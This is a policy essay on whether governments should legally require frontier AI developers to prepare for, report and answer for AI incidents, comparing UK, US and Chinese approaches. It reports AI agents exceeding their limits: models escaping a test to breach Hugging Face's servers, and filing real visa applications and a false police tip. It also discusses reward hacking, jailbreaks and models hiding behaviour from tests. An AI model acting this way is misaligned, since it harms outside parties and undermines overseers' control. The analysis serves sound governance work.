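# Legal duties on frontier AI developers to plan for incidents and answer for them

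## What counts as an AI incident, and how a state can make a company prepare for one

Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI incident is an event in which a model causes or contributes to serious harm or a breach of the limits set for it. The developer is often the first to know about an incident and may be the only party able to stop it. Governments have long required the bodies that the public relies on in an emergency to prepare for one, as Britain does for police forces, fire services and local councils under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Whether governments should place comparable duties on AI companies is a newer question, and the answer depends largely on what one means by an incident and by a duty.

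Suppose a company is testing a model's hacking skills in a closed environment, and the model gets out and breaks into another firm's servers, as OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in a case that OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July. Who should have had a plan for that? Whom must the tester tell, and how fast? The victim may not know where the attack came from: Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it learned whose models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. And who answers for the damage, when nobody told the model to do it? The case has company. Between July and October 2026 four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) taking unauthorised actions in training or testing. About half reached an outside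 party, by the count of a security company's co-founder in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*

### Kinds of incident

There is no settled definition of an AI incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) reports that the OECD, an intergovernmental body, compared regulations and incident databases and found that they disagree on whether an incident requires actual harm and whether a near miss qualifies. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one. An example would be an agent that finds a way out of its test environment but happens not to use it.

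*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a paper by officials at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates attacks on an AI system from harm caused by its use or failure. These two categories are probably too coarse for a legislator, because the second, which the paper calls "misuse or malfunction", covers events for which quite different parties are to blame. It helps to distinguish four kinds of incident.

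In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that break the limits set on it, without instruction from its operator or an attacker. If an agent obeys orders that a criminal has hidden in a web page, it is following an attacker's instructions. This is therefore not a control incident under the definition that three US agencies published in October 2026, as The National Law Review explains.

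In misuse by a person, a model does what a user asks and the user means harm. Raunak and Cihon's examples include a criminal who gets help making a bioweapon and a state that runs hacking operations through several customer accounts. Sean McGregor, who works on the AI Incident Database, writes in slides for NIST that if a developer does not intend its hosted model to serve a request, a user who gets an answer has also caused a security incident. By this standard, the more a company forbids its models to do, the more of its misuse cases also count as security incidents.

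Theft of model weights differs from the other incidents because the model has not yet done anything. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, out of the developer's reach. The theft matters because of what the thief can do next, which the developer may never see. Gomez and colleagues therefore include it among a few events that should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, along with a model helping someone towards weapons of mass destruction and a developer losing control of its model. They borrow the idea from World Health Organization rules that require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

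A model can malfunction and cause harm without anyone misusing it and without breaking out of the limits set on it. For example, it might give a wrong answer in the control room of a power grid, or flatter a troubled user deeper into a delusion. The line between malfunctions and control incidents is blurry. Raunak and Cihon list reward hacking, in which a model games its score instead of doing the task, under malfunction. But an agent that games its score by breaking into the server that holds the answers has surely caused a control incident as well. In the first hours of an incident, a company may not know whether its agent acted on its own or someone steered it, so a duty that depended on the answer would be hard to apply just when it mattered.

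### Where the cyber model fits and where it fails

Most large companies already have plans for cyber incidents, but these may not be enough for a control incident, in which the AI system is the source of the problem rather than the target. US law defines a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that jeopardises, without lawful authority, the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system, or that violates law or security policies. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guidance on the subject, gives seven examples, all of which involve an attacker targeting a computer system.

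This makes little difference to the affected firm, which has still suffered an intrusion. The TechRadar piece advises victims to report it as one. It matters more to the developer, whose security staff usually look for people trying to get in.

AI misuse and malfunction can fall outside the definition of a cyber incident. When a model helps someone make a biological weapon, nobody has breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of any system or data. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026) uses this example to argue that a government which handles such an event under its cyber arrangements will be unsure who leads, involve the wrong people and follow the wrong plan.

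The gap between AI incidents and cyber incidents can be overstated. The second half of the US definition covers violations of security policies, and an agent that breaks its operator's rules arguably commits one. Theft of model weights is a cyber incident on any reading. I expect responders would find that the practical work differs more than the definitions do.

An agent may have access to many tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. Investigators also struggle to reproduce incidents because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. Both problems came up at a NIST workshop in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react, MeriTalk reported.

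How quickly an incident unfolds affects what a plan must contain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes automatic circuit breakers for accidental losses of control, and a ladder of escalating measures for cases in which the AI works against its operators. For cases in which nobody could regain control by any means, it recommends investing beforehand in restricting what an AI could attack. If that is right, some of the most serious incidents can be addressed only by preparing for them.

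### The five stages of response

The voluntary federal practices of October 2026 divide incident handling into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

- **Prepare.** Before the test, the developer rehearses an escape, so that the night shift knows who may stop the run without asking anyone. The chip maker NVIDIA describes regular safety drills of this sort in its safety framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes.
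- **Detect.** Staff leave a fake password where the agent has no business looking. At two in the morning something uses it, and an alarm goes off.
- **Respond.** The night shift stops the run, pauses similar agents and cancels any real passwords the agent picked up. It also saves the logs, since investigators will need them.
- **Recover.** Engineers repair the controls and replay the recorded incident against them. They restart the agent only if the repaired controls would have caught it.
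- **Report.** The developer tells the firm whose server the agent entered, even if the agent only passed through on its way elsewhere, and then notifies whichever authorities the law requires.

Nelson and colleagues write that a separate team could once finish most responses to a cyber incident within a day or two and draw the lessons afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so they advise sharing lessons as soon as they emerge.

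The tools also vary with the kind of incident. A developer can respond to misuse by revoking a customer's access, restricting what its agents can do or returning to an earlier version of the model, all options in *AI Security Priorities* (2026). These measures have no effect on a stolen copy of the weights.

### From command to guidance

A state can use stricter or looser regulation to get companies to prepare for incidents. Under command-and-control regulation, the state prescribes what a firm must do and punishes it for not complying; *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) describes this as the traditional and most widely used approach. Under management-based regulation, the state requires a firm to make and follow a risk plan but lets it decide most of the content. Coglianese and Lazer gave this approach its name in *Management-Based Regulation*, after studying food safety, industrial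 safety and environmental protection. Under a light-touch framework, the state publishes standards or guidance that firms may depart from without penalty.

The same requirement, "have an incident plan", reads quite differently in each. The wordings below are illustrations, and the figures in them are invented.

| Form | How the requirement might read | What the state can punish |
|---|---|---|
| Command-and-control | "Keep a plan in the prescribed form. Stop every affected agent within 15 minutes of an alarm. Hold a drill each quarter." | Missing any item, even if no harm follows |
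| Management-based | "Work out how your models could cause an incident. Write a plan for it, follow the plan, test it and revise it at regular intervals." | Having no plan, having an inadequate one, or ignoring it |
| Light-touch | "Developers should consider keeping an incident plan. The annex describes good practice." | Nothing |

The scale combines how much detail the state supplies with whether it requires companies to comply, but the two can vary independently. The federal practices of October 2026 are detailed enough to specify which logs to keep, yet they aren't binding. A management-based statute might be only a page long and still carry heavy fines.

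The main argument for letting firms decide what their plans contain is that regulators know too little to decide it for them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue that a regulator who writes fixed rules must know in advance which actions and outcomes are right, and that AI is too varied and changes too fast for that. They would have firms document what a system is for, identify how it could fail or do harm, set up procedures against those failures, and keep the plan current, with outside auditors or regulators able to inspect it. Nelson and colleagues lend some support from ordinary cybersecurity, where they say the details of incident response now change too often, and vary too much between organisations, for one static publication to cover. A statute is unlikely to keep up any better than published guidance.

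That objection applies only to the details, though. A rule that every plan must name the person who can shut a model down would go out of date slowly. Coglianese and Crum agree that targeted prescriptions can accompany a management-based regime where good practice is clear, such as requiring a chatbot to point a user who asks about self-harm to a crisis line. They also allow for a stricter regime where the risk or a firm's record warrants it, up to requiring a regulator to approve the plan, which is fairly close to command-and-control.

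A state can also impose a general duty, which doesn't mention plans. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) explains that a committee of the US National Academies sorted regulations by whether they fix means or ends, and by whether they address one link in the chain of causes or the whole problem. A general duty fixes the end for the whole problem. Coglianese, in a presentation of the scheme, gives the example "Avoid a transportation accident." The AI version would require developers to avoid causing serious harm and let them decide whether a plan was worth making.

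### Before, during and after

Planning duties apply before anything has gone wrong, so a company can break one without having had an incident. An inspector can find out by asking for the plan.

Response duties require a developer to contain an incident, preserve the evidence and warn those in danger while the incident is under way. The law must specify what triggers these duties. If they begin only with confirmed harm, a developer that sees its model weights being copied out of its systems may have no duty to respond during the hours when a warning would help most. Reporting belongs partly to the response and partly to the aftermath. Lawmakers may be tempted to require only reporting, because a deadline for notifying an authority is easy to write. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the Frontier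 Model Forum, an industry body, cautions against assuming that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond.

Accountability comes after an incident, through fines, lawsuits, inquiries or a public explanation. These rules can be stricter or looser than the planning rules. A state could leave planning entirely to companies and still make them pay for the damage, or it could require elaborate plans and shield companies that follow them from penalties. Even guidance without penalties can matter at this stage. The National Law Review predicts that the voluntary federal practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably.

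Some think the state should set detailed duties, much as it does for emergency services, and punish companies that fail to meet them. Others think it should publish voluntary standards and let practice develop. A middle option would require each company to write and follow its own plan, and have the state check it.

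## The case for detailed legal duties

The argument for detailed duties starts from the possibility that officials will have little time to respond to an incident. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote a British think tank's 2025 report on AI emergencies, told TIME that officials facing a serious incident might pull levers and find them "not really attached to anything", when they needed action "perhaps within hours". The law can settle some questions before an incident, such as whom the company must call, what it must hand over, and who may order it to cut off a customer or withdraw a model. Otherwise officials and company lawyers will have to negotiate them during it.

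The people who lose most from a slow response often have no say in how the company prepares. Hugging Face, for instance, did not choose OpenAI's test procedures. Even an honest and well-run company therefore has too little reason to prepare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a year of drills costs $2 million and halves a 1% chance of an incident that does $1 billion of damage. The drills are worth $5 million to society, but a company that expects to pay for only a fifth of the damage values them at $1 million, so it skips them. Making the company liable for all the damage would close the gap only for damage it has the money to cover, and the worst incidents could do far more.

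Companies have promised to prepare anyway. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty of them pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish safety frameworks. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight never published one. They also note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems, meaning that a developer that stops alone may fall behind the others. Supporters of legal duties can accept that reasoning, since a law would bind the company's rivals too, at least within one country.

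One revised policy is weak evidence that companies drop promises when they are hardest to keep. The Seoul figure may be stronger evidence that promises are unreliable, because eight companies didn't publish a framework even though doing so takes very little effort.

### Emergency powers for Britain

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank where Shaffer Shane directs AI policy, had earlier urged the government to learn about new kinds of AI harm from incident reports rather than the news. Its September 2025 report goes much further, making 34 proposals for a UK AI bill. Gevao explains in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that the Centre modelled them on Britain's approach to biological security. Companies would have to report serious incidents to the government, and officials would run regular exercises with the leading AI companies. In a crisis, ministers could demand information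 from a company, direct what it does and, if necessary, restrict access to its models.

If a developer noticed someone using its model to map the control systems of several water companies, these proposals would require it to tell the government. Officials could then demand the logs, warn the water companies and order the developer to block the accounts. If the attacker kept opening new ones, ministers could make the developer withdraw the model from public use. The Centre believes that the government lacks these powers now. Britain has general emergency powers under the Civil Contingencies Act, but Shaffer Shane doubts that it should rely on laws that are 20 or 50 years old and were not written with AI in mind.

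The plan would give ministers these strong powers but place fairly light demands on companies before an incident. Shaffer Shane told TIME that preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than one would want, and planning for that. This approach is politically attractive because Britain could avoid the quarrel with Washington that European-style regulation of the models themselves has caused. But it depends heavily on the response, which may come too late if a thief already has the weights.

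The bill that the Centre hoped to shape does not exist. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* found neither a bill nor a consultation some 20 months later. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that by September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for AI legislation, but the government under the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had still made no progress towards it. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had said in August that binding rules could follow if voluntary arrangements proved inadequate.

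Some of the Centre's ideas appear in another bill instead. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security rules for Britain's essential services, and on 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* explains that secondary legislation will set out the details. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) interprets the new clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms anywhere in the world.

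The clause may cover less than that suggests. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that it applies when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. Miller sells security for AI agents and has an interest in stricter rules. But when an MP asked the minister in late November to name a case the clause would cover, he replied that he might need to send her one in writing, which is a bad sign for a clause meant to work in an emergency. Just before the government tabled the amendment, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that she feared any reporting duty might fall on the operators of essential services, who are the victims, and leave out the AI companies.

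The government has rejected a "kill switch" amendment to the same bill from Lord Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords. It was the closest proposal to the Centre's most drastic power. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports that ministers replied that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking a model at home would not stop people building or misusing it elsewhere.

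In early December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, gave a broader reason for not legislating. Asked about forcing developers to allow independent testing, he said that Britain might lose access to frontier models made in the United States and China, and that having "no one to regulate" would be just as bad as having no regulation, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. That access is fragile. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and the Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the US, though the institute has since resumed its work, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* noted in October.

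The worry is stronger for some duties than for others. A company might well hold a model back from a country that insists on inspecting it first, but it seems less likely to leave the British market over a duty to telephone an official within a day. California already requires large developers to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### When a company must raise the alarm

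A duty to report incidents must specify what triggers a report. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. They found that companies' safety frameworks have no consistent approach to escalation, and that there are no clear thresholds for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. One company might therefore call the government the night it sees worrying logs, while another with the same logs waits for its weekly safety meeting.

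This finding supports the case for detailed duties, since competing companies are unlikely to produce a common threshold by themselves. But Somani and colleagues are more cautious than some supporters of such duties. They advise developers to write and practise escalation protocols, and they suggest that governments "consider" mandatory reporting. They also point out that detection currently depends on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and that models may behave differently when tested. A legal threshold won't help much if the developer fails to detect the problem.

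Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a way to draw the line in advance. It borrows from safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ortega's regime has three phases.

In the preparatory phase, before a frontier model's public release, the developer writes a "national security case" arguing that the model poses no unacceptable threat, such as a biological weapon or a large cyber attack. One claim might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. The developer could support this claim with a trial in which such people did no better with the model than without it. Afterwards, any event that weakens a claim in the case counts as an incident.

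Ortega prefers this definition to the OECD's test for a serious hazard, which asks whether an event "could plausibly lead to" grave harm. Staff without an expert on water systems might not know whether an attack on a treatment plant meets that test, but they can compare what happened with what their company wrote. The definition also covers near misses, as nuclear rules do. In 2024 an American nuclear operator had to report that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign that the reactor was about to melt down.

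In the rapid response phase, the developer must notify a government agency as soon as it discovers an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency coordinates containment if necessary. In the final phase, which Ortega calls hardening defences, the agency can investigate the cause, with access to the model and the records, and order every relevant developer to fix the weakness it finds.

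Ortega illustrates this with an attack on an electricity grid. A criminal uses a model to write convincing fake emails to the grid's employees, presumably as a step towards shutting it down. In its national security case, the developer had conceded that the model could help with cyber attacks, but claimed that its safeguards would stop anyone from using it that way. The emails weaken that claim, so the developer has an incident to report. It cuts off the attacker's access, then phones the agency six hours after the discovery to describe the attack and pass on what it knows about the attacker. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not yet gone ahead and gives the attacker's details to the police.

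Twenty days after the report, the agency starts investigating. It obtains the complete log of the attacker's exchanges with the model and finds a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. It then generates more inputs that would have worked the same way and requires developers to test future models against them before release. Any developer whose national security case left out fake emails of this kind has to add them.

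The story goes smoothly partly because the developer is cooperative. It discovers the misuse itself, and Ortega leaves open how hard a developer should have to look. A less cooperative company could make as few claims as possible, so that few events would weaken them. To prevent this, Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

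A larger gap is that Ortega's regime covers only models that a developer has released to the public. The 24-hour rule would probably not have applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, because that happened during a test. The paper acknowledges that companies could write the same kind of case for models they use internally, and a legislature adopting the scheme now would have little reason to leave those models out.

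### China's emergency guide

China has gone furthest in applying ordinary emergency planning to AI. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services. According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide sorts incidents into ten categories, such as content breaches, data leaks and cyber attacks, and ranks their severity by the importance of the affected service and data, business losses and the level of harm.

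Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* summarises what providers should do at each of four stages:

- **Preparedness.** Write a response strategy, a detailed management plan and separate measures for each category and level of incident. Set up a response team, train it and hold drills. Keep libraries of forbidden keywords and strengthen defences against network attacks.
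- **Monitoring and early warning.** Decide what to watch, analyse the data and set up automatic alerts.
- **Response.** Assess the incident, activate the right plan, investigate, restore the service and test it. Report incidents at Level 3 or above immediately, and lesser ones through routine channels.
- **Review and improvement.** Evaluate the response, run simulations and record the lessons for next time.

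This is close to what a supporter of detailed duties would put in a statute, but it isn't one. The guide is advice to providers and to the departments that handle incidents. Zhang and colleagues set out where it sits among China's other rules:

| Instrument | What it covers | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI (2023) | Registration and security assessment before release, for services that can sway public opinion | Yes |
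| Cybersecurity Law (as amended in October 2025) | Cybersecurity in general, with new language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and oversight | Yes |
| National standard on generative AI (2025) | Technical requirements for training data, testing and monitoring, with mechanisms for rapid response | Recommended |
| Emergency-response guide (2025) | Plans, drills, alerts and reporting levels | Guidance |

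The binding parts also have a different purpose. To pass an assessment, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped. They want regulators to require developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety policies with set thresholds.

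Advice from a Chinese standards body may carry more weight than ordinary advice. Zhang and colleagues cite Chinese scholars who describe non-binding rules becoming binding. But a translator's note to the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) says it is unclear how far the state can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because competition is fierce and developers replace their models quickly.

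The Chinese state can act quickly without a detailed AI emergency law. In early 2026 companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and the authorities warned that it might misread instructions and delete important data. Central regulators quickly restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned firms. But the state already controls those organisations, so the episode is a poor guide to whether it could command a developer during a real emergency.

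### Commanding what one doesn't understand

The main objection to all these schemes is that the state would be giving orders about systems that the company understands far better. Fixed rules may also go out of date, but the company would still have this advantage even if officials could update the rules daily. Under Ortega's scheme, for example, investigators have to use access to a model's internal calculations to work out why a particular prompt got past its safeguards, and the paper does not address whether a government could do this.

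In Anthropic's 2026 incidents, the company's models reached real systems because someone had misconfigured a test environment and left it connected to the internet. In a TechRadar article on kill switches, an executive at a data company argues that no shutdown power would have prevented this. It would have helped to know which passwords and network routes an agent could reach, and to be able to cut off that agent alone. An official is unlikely to know such things about someone else's computers, and ordering everything to stop may cause more damage than the incident.

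Most governments don't seem ready either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found marked gaps in emergency response.

Supporters of detailed duties can reply that the state knows little partly because nobody has to tell it anything. In January 2026 PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group, complained to Parliament that the AI Security Institute would receive no incident data under the cyber bill as it then stood. The institute has staff who could interpret such reports. This reply is a good argument for duties to disclose, since a regulator can ask what went wrong without matching the company's expertise. It is a weaker argument for telling engineers how to configure a test.

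States have also built expertise when they needed it. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US nuclear regulator stationed at least two of its own staff at every plant. Chatham House points out that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre plays a central part in the country's response to crises, and that regulators brought in more technical expertise after the global financial crisis. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* suggests that frontier AI may eventually need its own regulator, perhaps with ministers holding powers until then. But the nuclear inspectors and the financial expertise both arrived after a disaster. AI models also change much faster than reactors, so a regulator would have to keep updating its expertise.

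The other reply is to prescribe results and drills and leave the methods to the company. A statute could require a developer to show that it can halt any of its agents within a set time, reach a named official at any hour, and preserve the logs while doing so. An inspector could arrive unannounced, choose an agent and time the shutdown. The inspector would need some technical knowledge, mainly to confirm that the agent had really stopped, but much less than designing the shutdown system would require.

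Officials still have to choose the time limit for a drill, and they may choose badly. Companies may also learn to pass drills without getting better at handling real emergencies, particularly if a model that is working against its operators behaves differently from one that stops when told to in a test.

Powers to direct a company during an incident are harder to defend in this way, because someone must choose an action within hours. Crude orders need the least expertise. Ortega recalls that on 11 September 2001 the Federal Aviation Administration closed American airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, and it didn't need to understand the hijackers' plan. An order to suspend a model is similar, if someone has already worked out who depends on it. For more complex orders, officials would probably end up asking the company what to order.

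Anyone who accepts the reply about results and drills gives up much of command-and-control regulation. The company would decide how to meet the requirements and write most of its own plan. The state could still punish a failed drill, even if no harm followed, and give orders in an emergency.

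## The case for standards without compulsion

The state must know what a good response looks like before it can punish a company for failing a drill. Supporters of a light-touch framework doubt that anyone knows this yet. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reported that NIST gathered more than 400 people to discuss AI incidents in May 2026, then warned that response procedures written for ordinary software "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, tells readers not to expect a list of best practices in its own guidance on the subject. If a legislature wrote the details into law now, companies might have to rehearse the wrong things for years.

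Companies have started to work out good practice by themselves. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) about a year before the federal practices of October 2026. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes fair agreement among those who advised NIST on the security of AI agents. They don't count a model's own refusal as a safeguard, since some attacks get past such defences more than 90% of the time, and several want at least one fixed control outside the model. No law required them to reach that view. But once experts agree on a precaution, a company that skips it can hardly claim that good practice is unknown.

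### Private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) offers the most developed alternative to a state regulator. Dean Ball was then a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies his plan would protect from some lawsuits.

Ball argues that rules for AI go out of date unusually fast. Many proposed laws apply only to models above some threshold, often the amount of computing power used in training. Developers then found they could greatly improve an existing model by training it further to reason through problems, and many of the thresholds would have missed the resulting models. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, because a model that would have been at the frontier last year is ordinary this year, and a small firm may be building it. It is even hard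 to say what counts as one model when developers adjust its weights almost weekly. Ball would therefore regulate the company and everything it builds, which is sensible, but a statute could do the same.

His doubts about the state's competence are harder to answer. Anyone overseeing AI will probably need to use AI, and governments adopt new technology slowly. Congress may also fail to fund the work even when both parties support it. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips but has old computer systems and too little money. He also expects companies to hesitate to give sensitive information to a regulator that might use it against them. And a single regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, such as lawyers and teachers, who might want it to slow the technology for their own reasons.

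Under Ball's scheme, the government would license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Each developer would choose whether to join. A certified developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) over its customers' misuse of its models. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so developers could shop for the most lenient one. Ball has the government oversee the private bodies partly to prevent this, but the government would then need enough expertise to tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one.

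Ball's scheme would protect certified developers from liability for misuse by customers, but they would still answer in court for a control incident. He accepts that if an OpenAI model escaped from a test and began defrauding people, the company "could and likely should" be liable. About fifteen months later, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which was quite close to his example, though it was a hack rather than a fraud. Victims of misuse would lose out under the scheme, because they could no longer sue a certified developer and would have to hope that certification had made misuse rarer.

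### Washington and the states

American federal policy has mostly favoured voluntary standards too. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, agencies are to promote AI incident response within existing doctrine and best practice, as Raunak and Cihon recount. The administration has mainly opposed state laws, which it thinks could confuse companies and slow them down. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*, counted about 600 American AI bills in 2024, of which about 100 became law. If each state defined an incident differently, comparing the definitions could delay a developer trying to contain an agent that has escaped its control.

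Google made a similar case in March 2025. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that the company asked for market-driven standards and a federal law overriding state rules on frontier models, and warned against "overbroad disclosure requirements". Anthropic, by contrast, lobbied Congress against a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

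The White House had also asked the public which regulations were holding AI back. *OSTP’s Misguided Effort to Deregulate AI* (Khosla, Fisher and Randolph, 2025) calls this "precisely the wrong question" and points out that some respondents asked for more regulation. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, proposed tiered, enforceable rules.

Fifty conflicting state laws would be a nuisance, especially during an emergency. That is a reason to have one national rule, but it supports a binding rule as much as a voluntary one.

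### The ten practices of October 2026

The best example of the light-touch approach is the list of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official communications, as ExecutiveGov explains. They are not using the phrase in its usual sense of a machine far more capable than any human.

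The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased ones with reduced safeguards, though they think some of the advice may suit companies that only use agents. They define control incidents and near misses as described earlier, and the limits an agent breaks can be "explicit or implicit". The National Law Review lists control incidents outside computer security, such as an agent moving machinery or spending money without authority.

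An Anthropic incident described in Hoefer (2026), *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, shows how the definitions work. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. The model hacked nothing and did little harm, but Hoefer thinks this looks like a control incident because the model left the practice environment without being told to. If it had found the real form but not submitted it, that might have been a near miss.

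In the other case, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Without the word "implicit", a company could argue in a case like this that its agent had broken no limit because nobody had thought to write that limit down.

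Across the five stages described earlier, the practices ask for a good deal:

- **Exercises.** The agencies want companies to hold drills, grade incidents by severity and bring in outside auditors. Companies should attack their own controls to find weaknesses, using both people and AI, but should use AI for this only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a training run or test begins.
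- **Evidence.** Investigators need the model's weights, the test environment and time-stamped logs that nobody can quietly alter, including records of actions that the controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, and any AI that helps should come from a different family of models, presumably because a close relative might share the same fault.
- **Restart.** Engineers should rebuild from copies they trust, test the alarms and shutdown controls, and write down what risk remains. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not reward the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it. A model that engineers penalise only when they catch it might, for example, learn to avoid being caught.
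- **Reporting.** Besides warning victims and meeting their legal duties, companies should voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, concentrating on what the agent did and why. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that they should inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible".

Supporters of guidance can point to its speed. The agencies published theirs about three months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, while Britain had gone two years without producing an AI bill.

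Guidance is easier to change than a statute, but an agency still has to decide to change it, and agencies do not always act quickly. The general incident guidance by Nelson and colleagues, on which the ten practices build, replaced an edition from August 2012. That edition had stayed in place for more than twelve years, throughout the rise of modern AI. NIST plans to revise the guidance again, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction.

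Other governments have relied on voluntary commitments. The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) calls for developers to maintain and test an incident plan but sets no penalties. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call contains no deadlines and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

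### "Must immediately disclose"

A week before the practices appeared, the White House had taken a much sterner tone. Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications and other incidents, and on 9 October the task force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair the harm. Officials said they were now requiring this, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

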